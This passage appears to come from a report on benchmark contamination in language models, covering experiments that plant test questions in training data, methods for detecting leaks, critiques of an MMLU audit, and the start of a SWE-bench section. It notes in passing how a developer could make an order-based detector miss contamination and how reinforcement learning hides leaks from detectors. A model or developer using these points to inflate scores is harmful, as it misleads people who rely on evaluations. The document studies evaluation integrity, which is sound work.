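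The formula also limits what a partial leak can explain. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. If a fifth of those puzzles had leaked and the model got every leaked one right, it must still have solved about 95% of the others. If half had leaked, it must have solved about 92% of the rest. Memorisation alone could explain a score that high only if nearly the whole test had leaked. This argument doesn't rule out a gain from training on similar tasks, because such practice raises *p* itself.

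Outsiders rarely know *f* or *q* for a commercial model. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) give one real figure for *f*. They searched a mixture of public training data for the translation tests they planned to use, and found at least one side of the translation for about 10% of the test examples. The experiments below mostly measure the gap between *q* and *p*.

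### Up to 3,162 copies of a maths test

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained dozens of small language models from scratch. The models had between 34 million and 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The training text came from educational web pages, and the researchers mixed in 0, 1, 3, 10, 32, 100, 316, 1,000 or 3,162 copies of the test set of the MATH benchmark, which has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. Each copy replaced an equal amount of web text, so the total amount of training stayed the same. The models then had to write out solutions, and software checked the final answers.

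Models trained on ten or fewer copies of the test did about as badly as models that had never seen it. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum.

For models this small, a hundred copies of the test were a far larger share of the training data than would get there by accident. One copy contains about 1.4 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and the models were trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so a hundred copies accounted for about 2% of the largest model's training data and a fifth of the smallest model's.

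Schaeffer and colleagues then altered the questions in two ways. One version reworded each question but kept its numbers and answer, and the other kept the wording but changed the numbers, and so the answer. Scores collapsed on both. Models of every size solved at most 0.04% of the altered problems (two in 5,000), even with 316 copies of the original questions in their training data. They had memorized the text of the solutions without learning any usable mathematics. However, models this small can't solve competition problems anyway, so the experiment doesn't show whether a more capable model would learn something general from the same solutions.

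Accuracy hardly moved at low doses, but a finer measure picked up even a single copy. That measure is cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to each next token of the correct solution. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted this formula to the loss on the test set:

*L*(*C*, *R*) = *E*(*R*) + *C*₀(*R*) × *C*^(−*α*(*R*))

*C* is the compute used for training and *R* is the number of copies. As compute grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches its floor, *E*. Without any copies, the floor was 3.594, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 2.7% for the correct token. With 316 copies, it was 0.0347, or about 97%. Almost every model trained on at least one copy had a loss below 3.594, which is lower than any amount of compute could achieve on clean data, according to the formula.

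This result is less alarming than it sounds because the floor comes from fitting a curve to five very small models and extrapolating it to infinity. A model that can solve the problems would presumably assign the correct tokens a probability much higher than 2.7%. A single copy of the test in the training data also didn't noticeably increase the number of problems the models solved.

### What later training and random sampling did to the gains

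Schaeffer and colleagues also trained some models for up to 16 times longer, using fresh web text. The extra training lowered the loss on the test for models that had seen few copies of it, but raised the loss for models that had seen many, because the fresh text diluted the copies. The dividing line was 32 copies for the 34-million-parameter model but only one copy for the 93-million-parameter model, so the larger model more easily lost the advantage it had gained from the copies.

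Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on selected examples, also had opposite effects. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate set of training problems lowered the test loss of models trained on fewer than ten copies of the test, made no difference at ten copies, and raised the loss above ten. But on the renumbered problems, the same fine-tuning improved the models' predictions in 14 of 17 conditions. The contaminated models were apparently learning some mathematics while forgetting the leaked solutions, and in models this small the forgetting had the larger effect. A model that gets worse on a test after fine-tuning on data that excludes the test may therefore be forgetting leaked solutions.

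Scores also depended on sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At 0, the model always picks the most probable one. Scores held steady up to a temperature of about 0.56 and then fell. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the score by a factor of about two in models trained on ten or fewer copies of the test questions, but by a factor of up to 40 in heavily contaminated models.

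A model reciting a solution has to get every token right. If it gives each correct token a probability of 99%, it has a 37% chance of reciting 100 tokens correctly and a 2% chance of reciting 400. In the largest model with 316 copies, raising the temperature to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on those of about 400. A model that understands the problem can presumably recover from an odd word by continuing another way.

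This simple calculation treats every token as equally risky. In fact the models usually became surer as they went along, since each recited token helped them find their place in the memorised text. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the loss on the token at position *t* as roughly *E* + *A* × *t*^(−*α*), which gives three cases:

- If *E* is well above zero, some risk remains at every token, and the chance of finishing falls exponentially with length.
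- If *E* is close to zero and *α* is 1 or less, the chance still falls towards zero, but more slowly.
- If *E* is close to zero and *α* is above 1, the risk shrinks so quickly that the chance levels off, and the model can recite solutions of any length.

The third case appeared only at high doses, and raising the temperature can push a model out of it.

The group also found that a widely used program for running benchmarks marked only about 70% of MATH's own reference solutions correct, because it removed the marker around the final answer before the checker could use it. Its developers fixed the bug in August 2025, but scores from earlier versions may be too low, and an error of that size could easily hide the effect of leaked test questions.

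### LeakScale and the facts no skill can supply

By contrast, Singh (2026) wrote the tasks in *LeakScale* so that ability would not help and any gain had to come from the leak. A task might involve a Python function that keeps every record whose value reaches some threshold. The model is given a code and four possible thresholds (3, 5, 7 and 9), and is told that a private registry assigns one of them to the code, but not which one. The model only picks a value, and fixed software inserts it into the program.

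Before testing any model, Singh ran all four versions of each program. Singh kept a task only if exactly one version passed every hidden check and each of the other three failed at least a quarter of them. This left 2,048 tasks, half in Python and half in SQL, a language for querying databases.

The models were Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. Retraining them from scratch would have been very expensive, so Singh trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a finished model. For each model and language, adapter A was trained on the registry entries for half of the tasks and adapter B on the entries for the other half. Each entry appeared 64 times in the training data, in two formats, along with unrelated material that was the same for both adapters. For every task, one adapter had therefore been trained on the answer and the other hadn't, which rules out the possibility that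 the leaked tasks were just easier.

The estimand, meaning the quantity that the experiment sets out to estimate, is the average effect of exposure on accuracy. For each task, take the share of 16 attempts that succeeded with the exposed adapter, subtract the share that succeeded with the unexposed one, and average the differences over all the tasks. For model *m* and programming language *d*:

*τ*(*m*, *d*) = (1 ÷ |*F*_d|) × Σ_f [ *Ȳ*(*m*, *d*, *E*_f, *f*) − *Ȳ*(*m*, *d*, *Ē*_f, *f*) ]

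The sum runs over each task *f* in *F*_d, the set of 1,024 tasks in that language. *E*_f is the adapter that saw the entry for task *f*, *Ē*_f is the other adapter, and *Ȳ* is the average success over the 16 attempts. The result is the gap *q* − *p* from the arithmetic above, with *q* and *p* measured on the same tasks.

Singh tested each task in its original form, in a reworded form, and in a form with the tables, columns or data fields renamed. The table gives accuracy on the original form and the percentage-point gains on all three.

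| Model and language | Fact not seen | Fact seen | Gain, original | Gain, reworded | Gain, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

All twelve gains are statistically distinguishable from zero, but they are modest for facts that the adapters had seen 64 times. Guessing gives 25% accuracy, so a model that recalled a share *r* of the facts and guessed the rest would score *r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ 4. By this formula, the results correspond to recalling between 4% and 14% of the facts. The gains are modest partly because Singh ran the adapters at 28% to 44% of full strength, with fairly random sampling. These settings were fixed in advance, but others would have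 produced different gains. The experiment is therefore better evidence that leaks raise scores than of how much they typically raise them.

### Why rewording removes one gain but not the other

Schaeffer's models lost all of their gain when the questions changed, while Singh's kept most of theirs. The main difference between the experiments is what leaked. Schaeffer and colleagues leaked whole solutions, so a model that can only recite them gives the wrong answer when the numbers in a problem change. Singh leaked a single fact, the link between a code and a value. Rewording the task or renaming its columns leaves that link intact, and the code still appears in the prompt.

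This doesn't fully explain the reworded MATH problems. Their numbers and answers had not changed, so the memorised solutions were still correct. The models failed on them anyway, probably because the new wording no longer led them to recall those solutions. Singh's prompts always contained the exact code that the adapter had learned, which made the fact much easier to recall.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on text that included several paraphrased versions of invented biographies and of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The models could then supply personal details from the biographies in reply to new prompts. When the prompt gave only a person's name, the 8-billion-parameter model did better than one that had seen many exact copies. But the same models couldn't answer the MMLU questions they had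 seen in paraphrase.

Training on test questions can hurt a model's performance on those questions if their format changes. Wei and colleagues put some questions from a test called WinoGrande into the training data in multiple-choice form, then presented them as sentences to complete. The models did worse on these than on questions they had never seen, and worse still when the training data contained more copies.

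Larger models may benefit more from training on reworded test questions. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) cite an experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gained more than 20 points on a benchmark after training on reworded versions of the benchmark's questions. They did not test rewording themselves because they expected results from their much smaller models to underestimate its effect.

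A sharp drop in score on reworded questions is good evidence that a model had memorised the originals, but a steady score does not prove that nothing leaked. *CleanScore* (2026) describes a 2025 study that tested twenty ways of updating a benchmark on ten models and five test sets. No method that preserved the meaning of the questions made the benchmark significantly more resistant to contamination across all five test sets. Changing the numbers in a question, and so its answer, makes it harder to answer by recall alone than rewording does.

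### Dose and model size

Raising scores on multiple-choice tests takes a much smaller leak than it did on MATH. Bordt and colleagues took questions from seven such benchmarks, inserted each one 4 to 144 times into web text used for training, and held back 10,000 other questions for comparison. The table shows accuracy for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio often recommended for making the best use of a fixed amount of compute.

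| Parameters | Clean questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

These measurements give values of *p* and *q* for the formula. If a fifth of the questions had leaked, the 774-million-parameter model's score would rise from 49.2% to 52.3% with four copies of each leaked question in the training data, and to 58.5% with 144. Four copies raised accuracy on the leaked questions by 15 points here, whereas ten copies had almost no effect on MATH. To pick the right option, a model only has to assign it a slightly higher probability than the alternatives, but to recite a solution it has to get hundreds of tokens right in a row.

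Larger models memorise more from the same number of copies of the test questions. When every model trained on the same 7 billion tokens, four copies raised the 124-million-parameter model's score by 5 points and the 1.6-billion-parameter model's by 20. Training on more text weakens the effect. Twelve copies raised the smallest model's score by 18 points when it trained on twice the recommended amount of text, but produced no measurable gain at 15 times that amount. When model size and training data increased together, the effect showed no clear trend.

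Wei and colleagues saw the same two tendencies in larger models. Their 8-billion-parameter models memorised more than their 1-billion-parameter ones, and the same copies had less effect among 500 billion tokens than among 100 billion. Even so, a single copy raised scores on three of their benchmarks in the models trained on 100 billion tokens. Memorising some of a test's questions mostly didn't improve scores on its other questions, and on WinoGrande it lowered them.

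Kocyigit and colleagues tested translation, using models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and 325 billion tokens of training text. They planted 1, 10 or 100 copies of each test sentence with its translation in that text. Scores on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100, rose by up to 30 points in the larger model, and its average gain was 2.5 times the smaller model's. Planting only the original sentences or only the translations had a small and inconsistent effect. To check whether the models had become better translators in general, the researchers also used a newer test that was not in the training data. Gains on the planted test were up to 26 points larger.

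A model also seems to need some ability before a leak can help it. Achinese, Wolof and Yoruba were almost absent from the training data, and even 100 copies left the scores in these languages close to zero. Yet among the languages the model did know, the leak helped more with translation out of English, where the model had started worse, than with translation into English.

### How much a model forgets

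The effect of leaked questions also depends on when in training the model sees them. Bordt and colleagues planted test questions early in the training of a small model and then continued with new text. By the time the model had trained on seven times the recommended amount of text, it did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on questions it had never seen. When they kept repeating the same 100 million tokens instead of using new text, the model kept part of its advantage on the planted questions.

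A repeat of the experiment used OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Adding four copies of each of four benchmarks to its training data raised its accuracy by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared, though about 2 points remained on two of the benchmarks.

Part of the forgetting comes from weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at each training step. The share of an early update that survives until a later step is the product of all the shrinkages in between:

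*w* = (1 − *γ*₁*λ*) × (1 − *γ*₂*λ*) × … × (1 − *γ*ₙ*λ*)

Here *γ* is the learning rate at each step and *λ* is the strength of the decay. If *γ* stays at 0.0003 and *λ* is 0.1, each step removes 0.003% of what is left of the update, and after 100,000 steps only about 5% remains. In the experiments, models forgot even faster. Bordt and colleagues used the formula to estimate that Llama 3 405B, a much larger model than any they could train, had probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data. This estimate is an extrapolation, since nobody deliberately added test questions to that model's training data.

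Wei and colleagues found that a model retains leaked text better when it appears late in training. When they planted text in different quarters of a run, the final model had not memorised text from the first quarter, but it had memorised text from the last quarter more firmly than text spread over the whole run. In the translation experiment and the smaller models of Bordt and colleagues, however, repeats spread evenly through training had the largest lasting effect. This is worrying because developers normally shuffle their data, which would spread copies of a popular test in the same way.

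Test questions that a model appears to have forgotten may still affect its later scores. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, trained models with 0.5 billion to 4 billion parameters on five copies of two tests, GSM8K for maths and MBPP for programming, and then on more than 23 billion tokens of other text. By the end, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones. Both groups then went through the same additional training on clean problems, after which the contaminated models scored 2 to 4 points higher in most cases.

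Each of these gaps is weak evidence on its own. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the difference between two models that each get about half of them right has a margin of error of nearly four points. The evidence comes mainly from the gap appearing in several models and on both tests.

The effect of the leak depended on the kind of additional training. After fine-tuning on worked solutions, the contaminated models were ahead only on the leaked tests. After reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, they were also ahead, by a smaller margin, on related tests that had not leaked. Some of what they gained from the leak was therefore real skill, or at least familiarity with the question format.

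This need not contradict Schaeffer's finding that fine-tuning hurts heavily contaminated models, because the two experiments compare different things. Schaeffer and colleagues compared a contaminated model before and after fine-tuning, whereas Kocyigit and Yildirim compared a contaminated model with a clean one after both had had the same training. A contaminated model can get worse with fine-tuning and still score higher than a clean one. The amount of contamination was also very different. Schaeffer's result was for models that had recently seen more than ten copies of the test data, while Kocyigit and Yildirim's models had seen five copies, followed by much other training data.

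### What small models and adapters can show about frontier models

The models in each comparison differed only in whether their training data included test questions, so these experiments show that including the questions caused the gains. Only the companies that build frontier models can run such a comparison on them, and they have little reason to pay to train a second, deliberately contaminated version.

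The numbers from these experiments don't apply directly to frontier models, which have far more parameters and training data. Scores on MATH jumped when the leaked test made up about 2% of the largest model's training data. For Llama 3 70B, which trained on 15 trillion tokens, 2% would be more than 200,000 copies of the test. The true threshold would probably be much lower, because large models memorise more from each copy. But more training data also dilutes each copy, and experiments at this scale cannot show which effect is larger.

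The experiments also don't test models that can almost solve a problem by themselves. Schaeffer's models could solve almost nothing without the leak, and Singh designed the tasks so that no model could solve them without it. A frontier model that has narrowed a hard problem to two approaches might need only a faint memory of the solution to choose the right one. That would be hard to distinguish from skill, and it could mean that small leaks help strong models more than these results suggest.

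Adapters make experiments on larger models feasible, but they simulate a particular kind of leak, with concentrated, repeated exposure at the end of training. Singh says the results measure the effect of that procedure, not of ordinary leaks through the web. They are more relevant to a developer who fine-tunes a model on material containing test answers. There was only one adapter per model and language for each half of the tasks, so the error margins don't show how much the gains would change if Singh repeated the training.

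A developer could measure the effect in a frontier model without training it twice. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) proposes planting some test items in the training data, each at a known number of copies. The model's accuracy on those items shows how much a given number of copies helps, which lets a tester estimate what the model would have scored without the leak. The paper tried the method on Wei's models, using simulated 500-question tests in which 30% of the questions had leaked, and compared its estimates with the scores of models that had never seen the questions. For a commercial model, the developer would have to plant the items before training began and tell testers which ones they were.

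## Methods for finding test questions in a finished model

Outsiders who suspect that a model was trained on test questions usually can't see the training data, and the developer may not want to help. Their other options depend on how much access the developer gives them.

| Method | What the tester needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Text matching | The training data | Misses rewordings, flags common phrases |
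| Canary strings | Chat access, or a developer who filters | Copies often lack the string |
| Min-K% Prob | The probability of each token | Predictable text looks familiar |
| Order test | The probability of long stretches of text | Misses shuffled or reworded copies |
| Recall prompts | Chat access | Models can guess the missing text |

### Searching the training data

The most direct method is to search the training data for each test question. An exact search would miss a copy with one changed comma, so researchers look for shared n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens. The earlier question "A train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 11:05. How many minutes does the journey last?" has 16 words and therefore nine 8-grams. If the training data includes a worksheet with the same first sentence followed by a different question, the nine matching words make up 56% of the test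 question but contain only two of its 8-grams, or 22%.

Whether this counts as contamination depends on the rule. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) lists several that developers have used. For GPT-3, OpenAI flagged a test item if it shared one n-gram with the training data, with *n* between 8 and 13. For PaLM, Google flagged an item only if more than 70% of its 8-grams appeared in the training data. For GPT-4, OpenAI searched the training data for three random 50-character strings from each item. If *n* is 8, the train question counts as contaminated under the GPT-3 rule but not under Google's.

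Strict matching rules miss many test questions that were in the training data. When Singh and colleagues raised *n* from 8 to 10, the share of flagged questions in PIQA, a test of everyday physics, fell from 67.9% to 33.8%, and many of the questions no longer flagged had apparently helped the model. Loose rules flag coincidences, such as a maths problem that shares the phrase "a mosaic with chips of" with an unrelated page. No n-gram rule can catch a translation or a thorough rewording. For most commercial models, outsiders can't run the search and have to rely on the developer's own search.

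A canary string is a long random marker that a benchmark's makers put in every file so that developers can find and discard any document containing it. BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 language tasks, includes one. The string protects a benchmark only if developers filter for it and people who copy the questions also copy the string, which someone quoting a single question in a blog post won't do. Outsiders can also ask a model to complete the string. If it succeeds, its training data almost certainly included the string, but perhaps only in a discussion of canary strings. Even if it fails, the training data may have included the questions without the string.

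### Whether a match raised the score

Finding a question in the training data doesn't show that it helped the model. Singh and colleagues (no connection to the LeakScale experiment by another Singh) address this with a method called ConTAM, which judges a matching rule by the difference between the score on the whole benchmark and the score on the questions the rule leaves unflagged:

estimated performance gain = score on all questions − score on clean questions

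Suppose a model scores 68% on a test of 1,000 questions, but 60% on the 600 questions that a rule does not flag. The estimated gain is 8 points. To check whether chance could explain the gain, ConTAM divides it by the standard error for the 600 unflagged questions, which is √(0.68 × 0.32 ÷ 600), or 1.9 points. The result is about 4.2, far too large to be due to chance.

Singh and colleagues applied this to 13 benchmarks and seven open models. On COPA and SIQA, two tests of everyday reasoning, their rules flagged up to about half of the questions, but no model gained measurably. The largest Llama 1 model, however, gained an estimated 18 points on HumanEval, a coding test, and 25 points on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The most reliable rule counted only the longest matching passage in each question. It found significant gains in 54 of the 91 model-benchmark pairs, compared with 33 to 37 for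 the other rules.

The estimated gain is only a correlation. Questions that appear widely on the web may also be easier, in which case a model would do better on them even if it had never seen them. Singh's LeakScale avoided this problem by testing the same tasks with and without exposure, but that requires control over the training. Choosing the rule and threshold that give the strongest result can exaggerate the gain. ConTAM also fails when a rule flags nearly every question, because too few clean ones remain for comparison.

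### Token probabilities

A tester without access to the training data can look for signs of memorisation in the probabilities that a model assigns to a test question. Unfamiliar text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probabilities, and Min-K% Prob uses this pattern. The tester takes the least probable K% of the tokens and averages the logarithms of their probabilities. With K = 20, a ten-token sentence is scored on its two least probable tokens. If their probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1, the average is −1.96. If they are 0.01 and 0.001, it is −5.76. A sentence that scores −1.96 is more likely to have been in the training data than one that scores −5.76.

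Choosing a cutoff is difficult because a sentence made of clichés scores high whether or not the model has seen it. Researchers therefore usually report a detector's AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen seen question above a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 50%. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work showing that methods that don't search the training data don't detect contamination accurately.

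### The order of the questions

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, found a way to control the rate of false alarms. A public benchmark file lists its questions in a particular order. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file would assign it a higher probability than other orders only by chance, whereas a model trained on the file may have memorised the order.

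The tester measures the probability of the file in its published order and in *m* shuffled orders. If *b* of the shuffled versions are more probable than the published one, then:

*p* = (*b* + 1) ÷ (*m* + 1)

If none of 99 shuffles beats the published order, *p* is 1/100, because the published order would rank first among the 100 orders by chance 1 time in 100. If four shuffles beat it, *p* is 5/100. The *p* value is not the probability that the model is clean. A tester who checked 100 clean benchmarks would expect about one of them to produce a *p* of 1/100.

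Stronger evidence would take very many shuffles, so Oren and colleagues developed a version of the test that needs fewer. They split the file into, say, 50 groups of 20 questions and shuffle only within each group. For each group, they subtract the average log probability of the shuffled versions from that of the published order. In a clean model, these differences should average zero. If they average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is 1 ÷ √50, or about 0.14, which puts the average about 3.5 standard errors above zero. In a clean model, an average at least that high would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

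To check that the detection test works, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on text containing ten planted test sets. The detection test easily caught every set planted ten or more times and began to work reliably at about four copies. It missed all three sets planted once, though even a single copy raised some scores in experiments by Wei and colleagues.

Oren and colleagues then tested several open models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and found little evidence that these had been trained on whole benchmark files. The clearest exception was Mistral on a set of school science questions, with a *p* of 0.001, which is borderline given how many tests they ran. When *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the method to multilingual benchmarks, however, it flagged every model except one version of Gemma.

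Some of those flags may be false alarms. The guarantee holds only if the published order is arbitrary, and many files group related questions. XQuAD, one of the flagged benchmarks, has several questions about each passage, and keeping them together could make the text more predictable even to a model that had never seen it. Oren and colleagues suspected this problem in at least 14 of the 57 subject files of MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test. A developer can also easily make the test miss contamination deliberately, by shuffling a benchmark before training on it so that there is no preferred order to find.

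### Asking the model to recall an item

Testers with only chat access can ask a model to complete a test item, as OpenAI has done with coding problems. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes two variants. In a name cloze, the tester removes a name from a passage in a book and asks the model for it. In TS-Guessing, the tester hides one of the wrong answers to a multiple-choice question and asks the model to fill it in. Knowing the subject isn't enough to work out the exact wording of a wrong answer, so an exact match suggests that the model has seen the question.

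Testers can also ask a model the same question many times and measure how similar its answers are, since a model that has memorised a solution tends to repeat it. *Generalization or Memorization* (2024) used this method, called CDD, and reported strong evidence that ChatGPT had been trained on HumanEval. But a model may also repeat itself because the problem is easy or has one obvious solution.

### The March 2026 audit of MMLU

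Reddy M and Karmakar combined three methods to audit six models on MMLU: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B. None of these is a leading model at the end of 2026. They reported that 13.8% of the questions were contaminated, that rewording the questions lowered the models' scores by 7.0 points on average, and that 72.5% of the questions showed signs of memorisation.

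The 13.8% comes from a web search for 513 questions, nine from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. A question counted as contaminated if the top five search snippets contained both the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's 8-grams. The figure measures how many questions are easy to find online, and it is the same for every model. The figures for individual subjects are very rough. Philosophy's 66.7% is six questions out of nine, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 93%.

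The paper also estimates that contamination raised scores by 3.0 to 5.4 points, depending on the category, and attributes the method to ConTAM. But ConTAM compares scores on different sets of questions, while the paper multiplies accuracy by the contamination rate and by 0.4, a number it doesn't explain. This formula would give a positive gain even if the models had done worse on the contaminated questions, so the estimates are not evidence that contamination raised scores.

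For the rewording test, GPT-4o rewrote 100 questions, once in different words and once with the key people or things described indirectly. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the originals to 56.4% on the reworded versions and 54.5% on the indirect ones. Llama and Qwen each lost 14.6 points on the indirect versions, while GPT-4o gained 0.6. GPT-4o may have had an advantage on questions it had written itself. Indirect descriptions also make a question harder even for someone who has never seen it, so the drop does not measure memorisation. The paper's breakdown by subject gives a different average for the original questions, 66.0%, which would make the drop on the indirect versions 11.5 points.

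Reddy M and Karmakar say the largest drops in the rewording test, 19.8 points each in law and ethics, were in the subjects that the web search found most contaminated. But the figures they cite for this are mostly for accounting and philosophy, and none of the six subjects in the rewording test appears in their list of the 15 most contaminated.

The 72.5% comes from hiding either a wrong answer or one long word in the question. A question counted as memorised if the model supplied the exact word or at least half of the wrong answer's tokens. Some hidden words are easy to guess from context, such as the one in "A train leaves at 9:40 and ___ at 11:05". The paper's estimate of the chance of guessing the word, about 0.002%, assumes a random pick from a dictionary. Wrong answers can also be predictable. If three of the options are "True, True", "False, False" and "True, False", the missing one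 is obviously "False, True". The audit needed a control group of unpublished questions to show how often models succeed by guessing.

DeepSeek-R1's results seem to come from a scoring fault. It never supplied an exact word or answer, but it had the most partial matches, 76.6%. The paper calls this pattern "distributed memorization". But R1 got only 29% of the original four-option questions right, barely better than guessing and far below the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. Software that misread R1's long replies could explain both results. The audit shows that many MMLU questions are easy to find online and that some models are sensitive to wording, but not that models have memorised most of the test.

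### Reasoning models

Most of these detectors predate reasoning models, which developers typically train on worked solutions and then with reinforcement learning. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten detectors on models whose training had included half the questions from six benchmarks. The table gives average AUCs for three of the detectors. LiRA compares the model's probabilities with those of a reference model.

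| Detector | After training on leaked solutions | After further reinforcement learning | Leak at the very end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 89% | 80% | 52–66% |
| Min-K% Prob | 75% | 61% | 55–62% |
| CDD | 56% | 55% | 50–56% |

The first two columns are for a model with 7 billion parameters, and the last covers four models that were already good at reasoning. The AIME maths sets have only 30 questions each, so the figures for individual benchmarks are noisy, but the overall decline is clear.

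Reinforcement learning hid the leak without removing its benefit. The contaminated 7-billion-parameter model still scored 45.6% on average after reinforcement learning on clean questions, compared with 40.5% for a model that had clean data throughout. Detectors like Min-K% depend on a gap in loss (lower for more probable answers):

gap = average loss on unseen questions − average loss on seen questions

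In an invented example, reinforcement learning might lower the loss from 0.50 to 0.28 on unseen questions and from 0.30 to 0.25 on seen ones, so the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.03. Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller gap mainly to clipping, a common safeguard that limits how much one update can change the probability of an answer. Clipping mostly suppresses unusual correct answers, which are more common on unseen questions, so the model's typical answers to those questions become more probable. With one training method, the AUC of a simple loss detector fell from 75% to 58% with clipping, but only to 74% without it.

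When the leak came at the very end of training, scores rose by 3 to 12 points and the detectors did little better than guessing. The models also became more confident on the unseen half of each benchmark. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had learned ways of reasoning, not just particular solutions. If so, part of the gain may be real skill at that kind of question, much like the gain from training on similar tasks.

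A model can also be trained on test questions during reinforcement learning. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that probability tests then fail because reinforcement learning never directly teaches the model to reproduce a given text. On two models with 7 billion parameters, Min-K%, one such test, had average AUCs of 49% and 42%.

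Their alternative, Self-Critique, asks the model for a solution and then for a different one. At each token it measures entropy, which is high when the model spreads probability over many possible next tokens. If the pattern of entropy is nearly the same in both solutions, the model may be stuck on a line of reasoning that training rewarded. The average AUCs were 70% and 64%. The tester needs only the few most probable tokens at each step, which some commercial services provide.

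An AUC of 70% is too low to tell whether a particular question was seen in training. If the scores of seen and unseen questions follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that wrongly flags 10% of unseen questions would catch only about 30% of the seen ones. In a 100-question test with 20 leaked questions, the detector would flag about six leaked questions and eight clean ones. In the short training runs by Wang and colleagues, adding test questions to the reinforcement learning made no significant difference to scores, so the leak may not have mattered much.

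### Publishing a benchmark that nobody can train on

Because detection is so unreliable, *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing benchmarks in a form that models can answer but not learn from. As a language model reads a question, it computes lists of numbers called keys and values for every token, which it uses when writing its answer. The paper proposes publishing these stored numbers, called the KV cache, along with one further set of internal numbers and the correct answer in plain text, while keeping the question secret.

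The scheme requires that recovering the question be impractical, that the model answer about as well from the cache as from the text, and that other models be able to use a translated version of the cache. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite work on connecting parts of different neural networks as evidence that translation is possible. Their main argument includes no experiment on an actual benchmark.

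Keeping the question secret looks very hard. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) describes how someone with the cache and the model's weights can reconstruct the text. Al-Lawati and colleagues reply that such attacks are much less effective on newer models, and that internal representations lose information. But *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts almost always produce different internal states, and recovers exact prompts by trying each possible token in turn until the internal states match. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) recovers up to 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly from the last layer of GPT-2, a small, old model.

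A full KV cache seems especially easy to attack this way. The keys in a model's first layer depend only on each token and its position, so an attacker with the weights could compare them with the keys for every possible token. Adding noise or deleting parts of the cache would make this harder but might change the model's answers. Withholding the weights would also help, though outsiders would then have to rely on whoever holds the weights to encode the questions.

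Keeping a question secret may not prevent training on it. If a model can write an answer from the cache, a developer can treat the cache as a fixed input and train the model to write the published answer. Al-Lawati and colleagues argue that training needs the original tokens, but their argument applies to learning the question's text, not to matching answers with caches. Keeping the answers private would prevent this kind of training, but it would again require a trusted tester.

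The format would also prevent outside reviewers from spotting faulty questions, and a commercial model could take the test only if its developer let testers load a cache into it. Al-Lawati and colleagues acknowledge that the format suits single questions much better than tests in which a model's actions change what it sees next. It is therefore a poor fit for games like those in ARC-AGI-3 and for most tests of AI agents.

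## Audits of the SWE-bench coding tests

SWE-bench is a family of coding tests made from public software projects. Outside reviewers have found many faults in the grading, and models have learned some of the published answers in training. In February 2026 OpenAI found both problems in SWE-bench Verified, the best-known version.

### How a bug report becomes a test item

People who find a bug in an open-source project usually describe it in a public post called an issue. Someone then proposes a change to the code, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it if they are satisfied. *SWE-bench* (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests from popular projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests, which left 2,294 items.

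The model is given the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to solve the problem. It is not given the tests that grade its answer. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a successful fix. Others pass both before and after the human fix, and are used to check whether the model's change broke something else. The attempt counts as a success only if every test passes.

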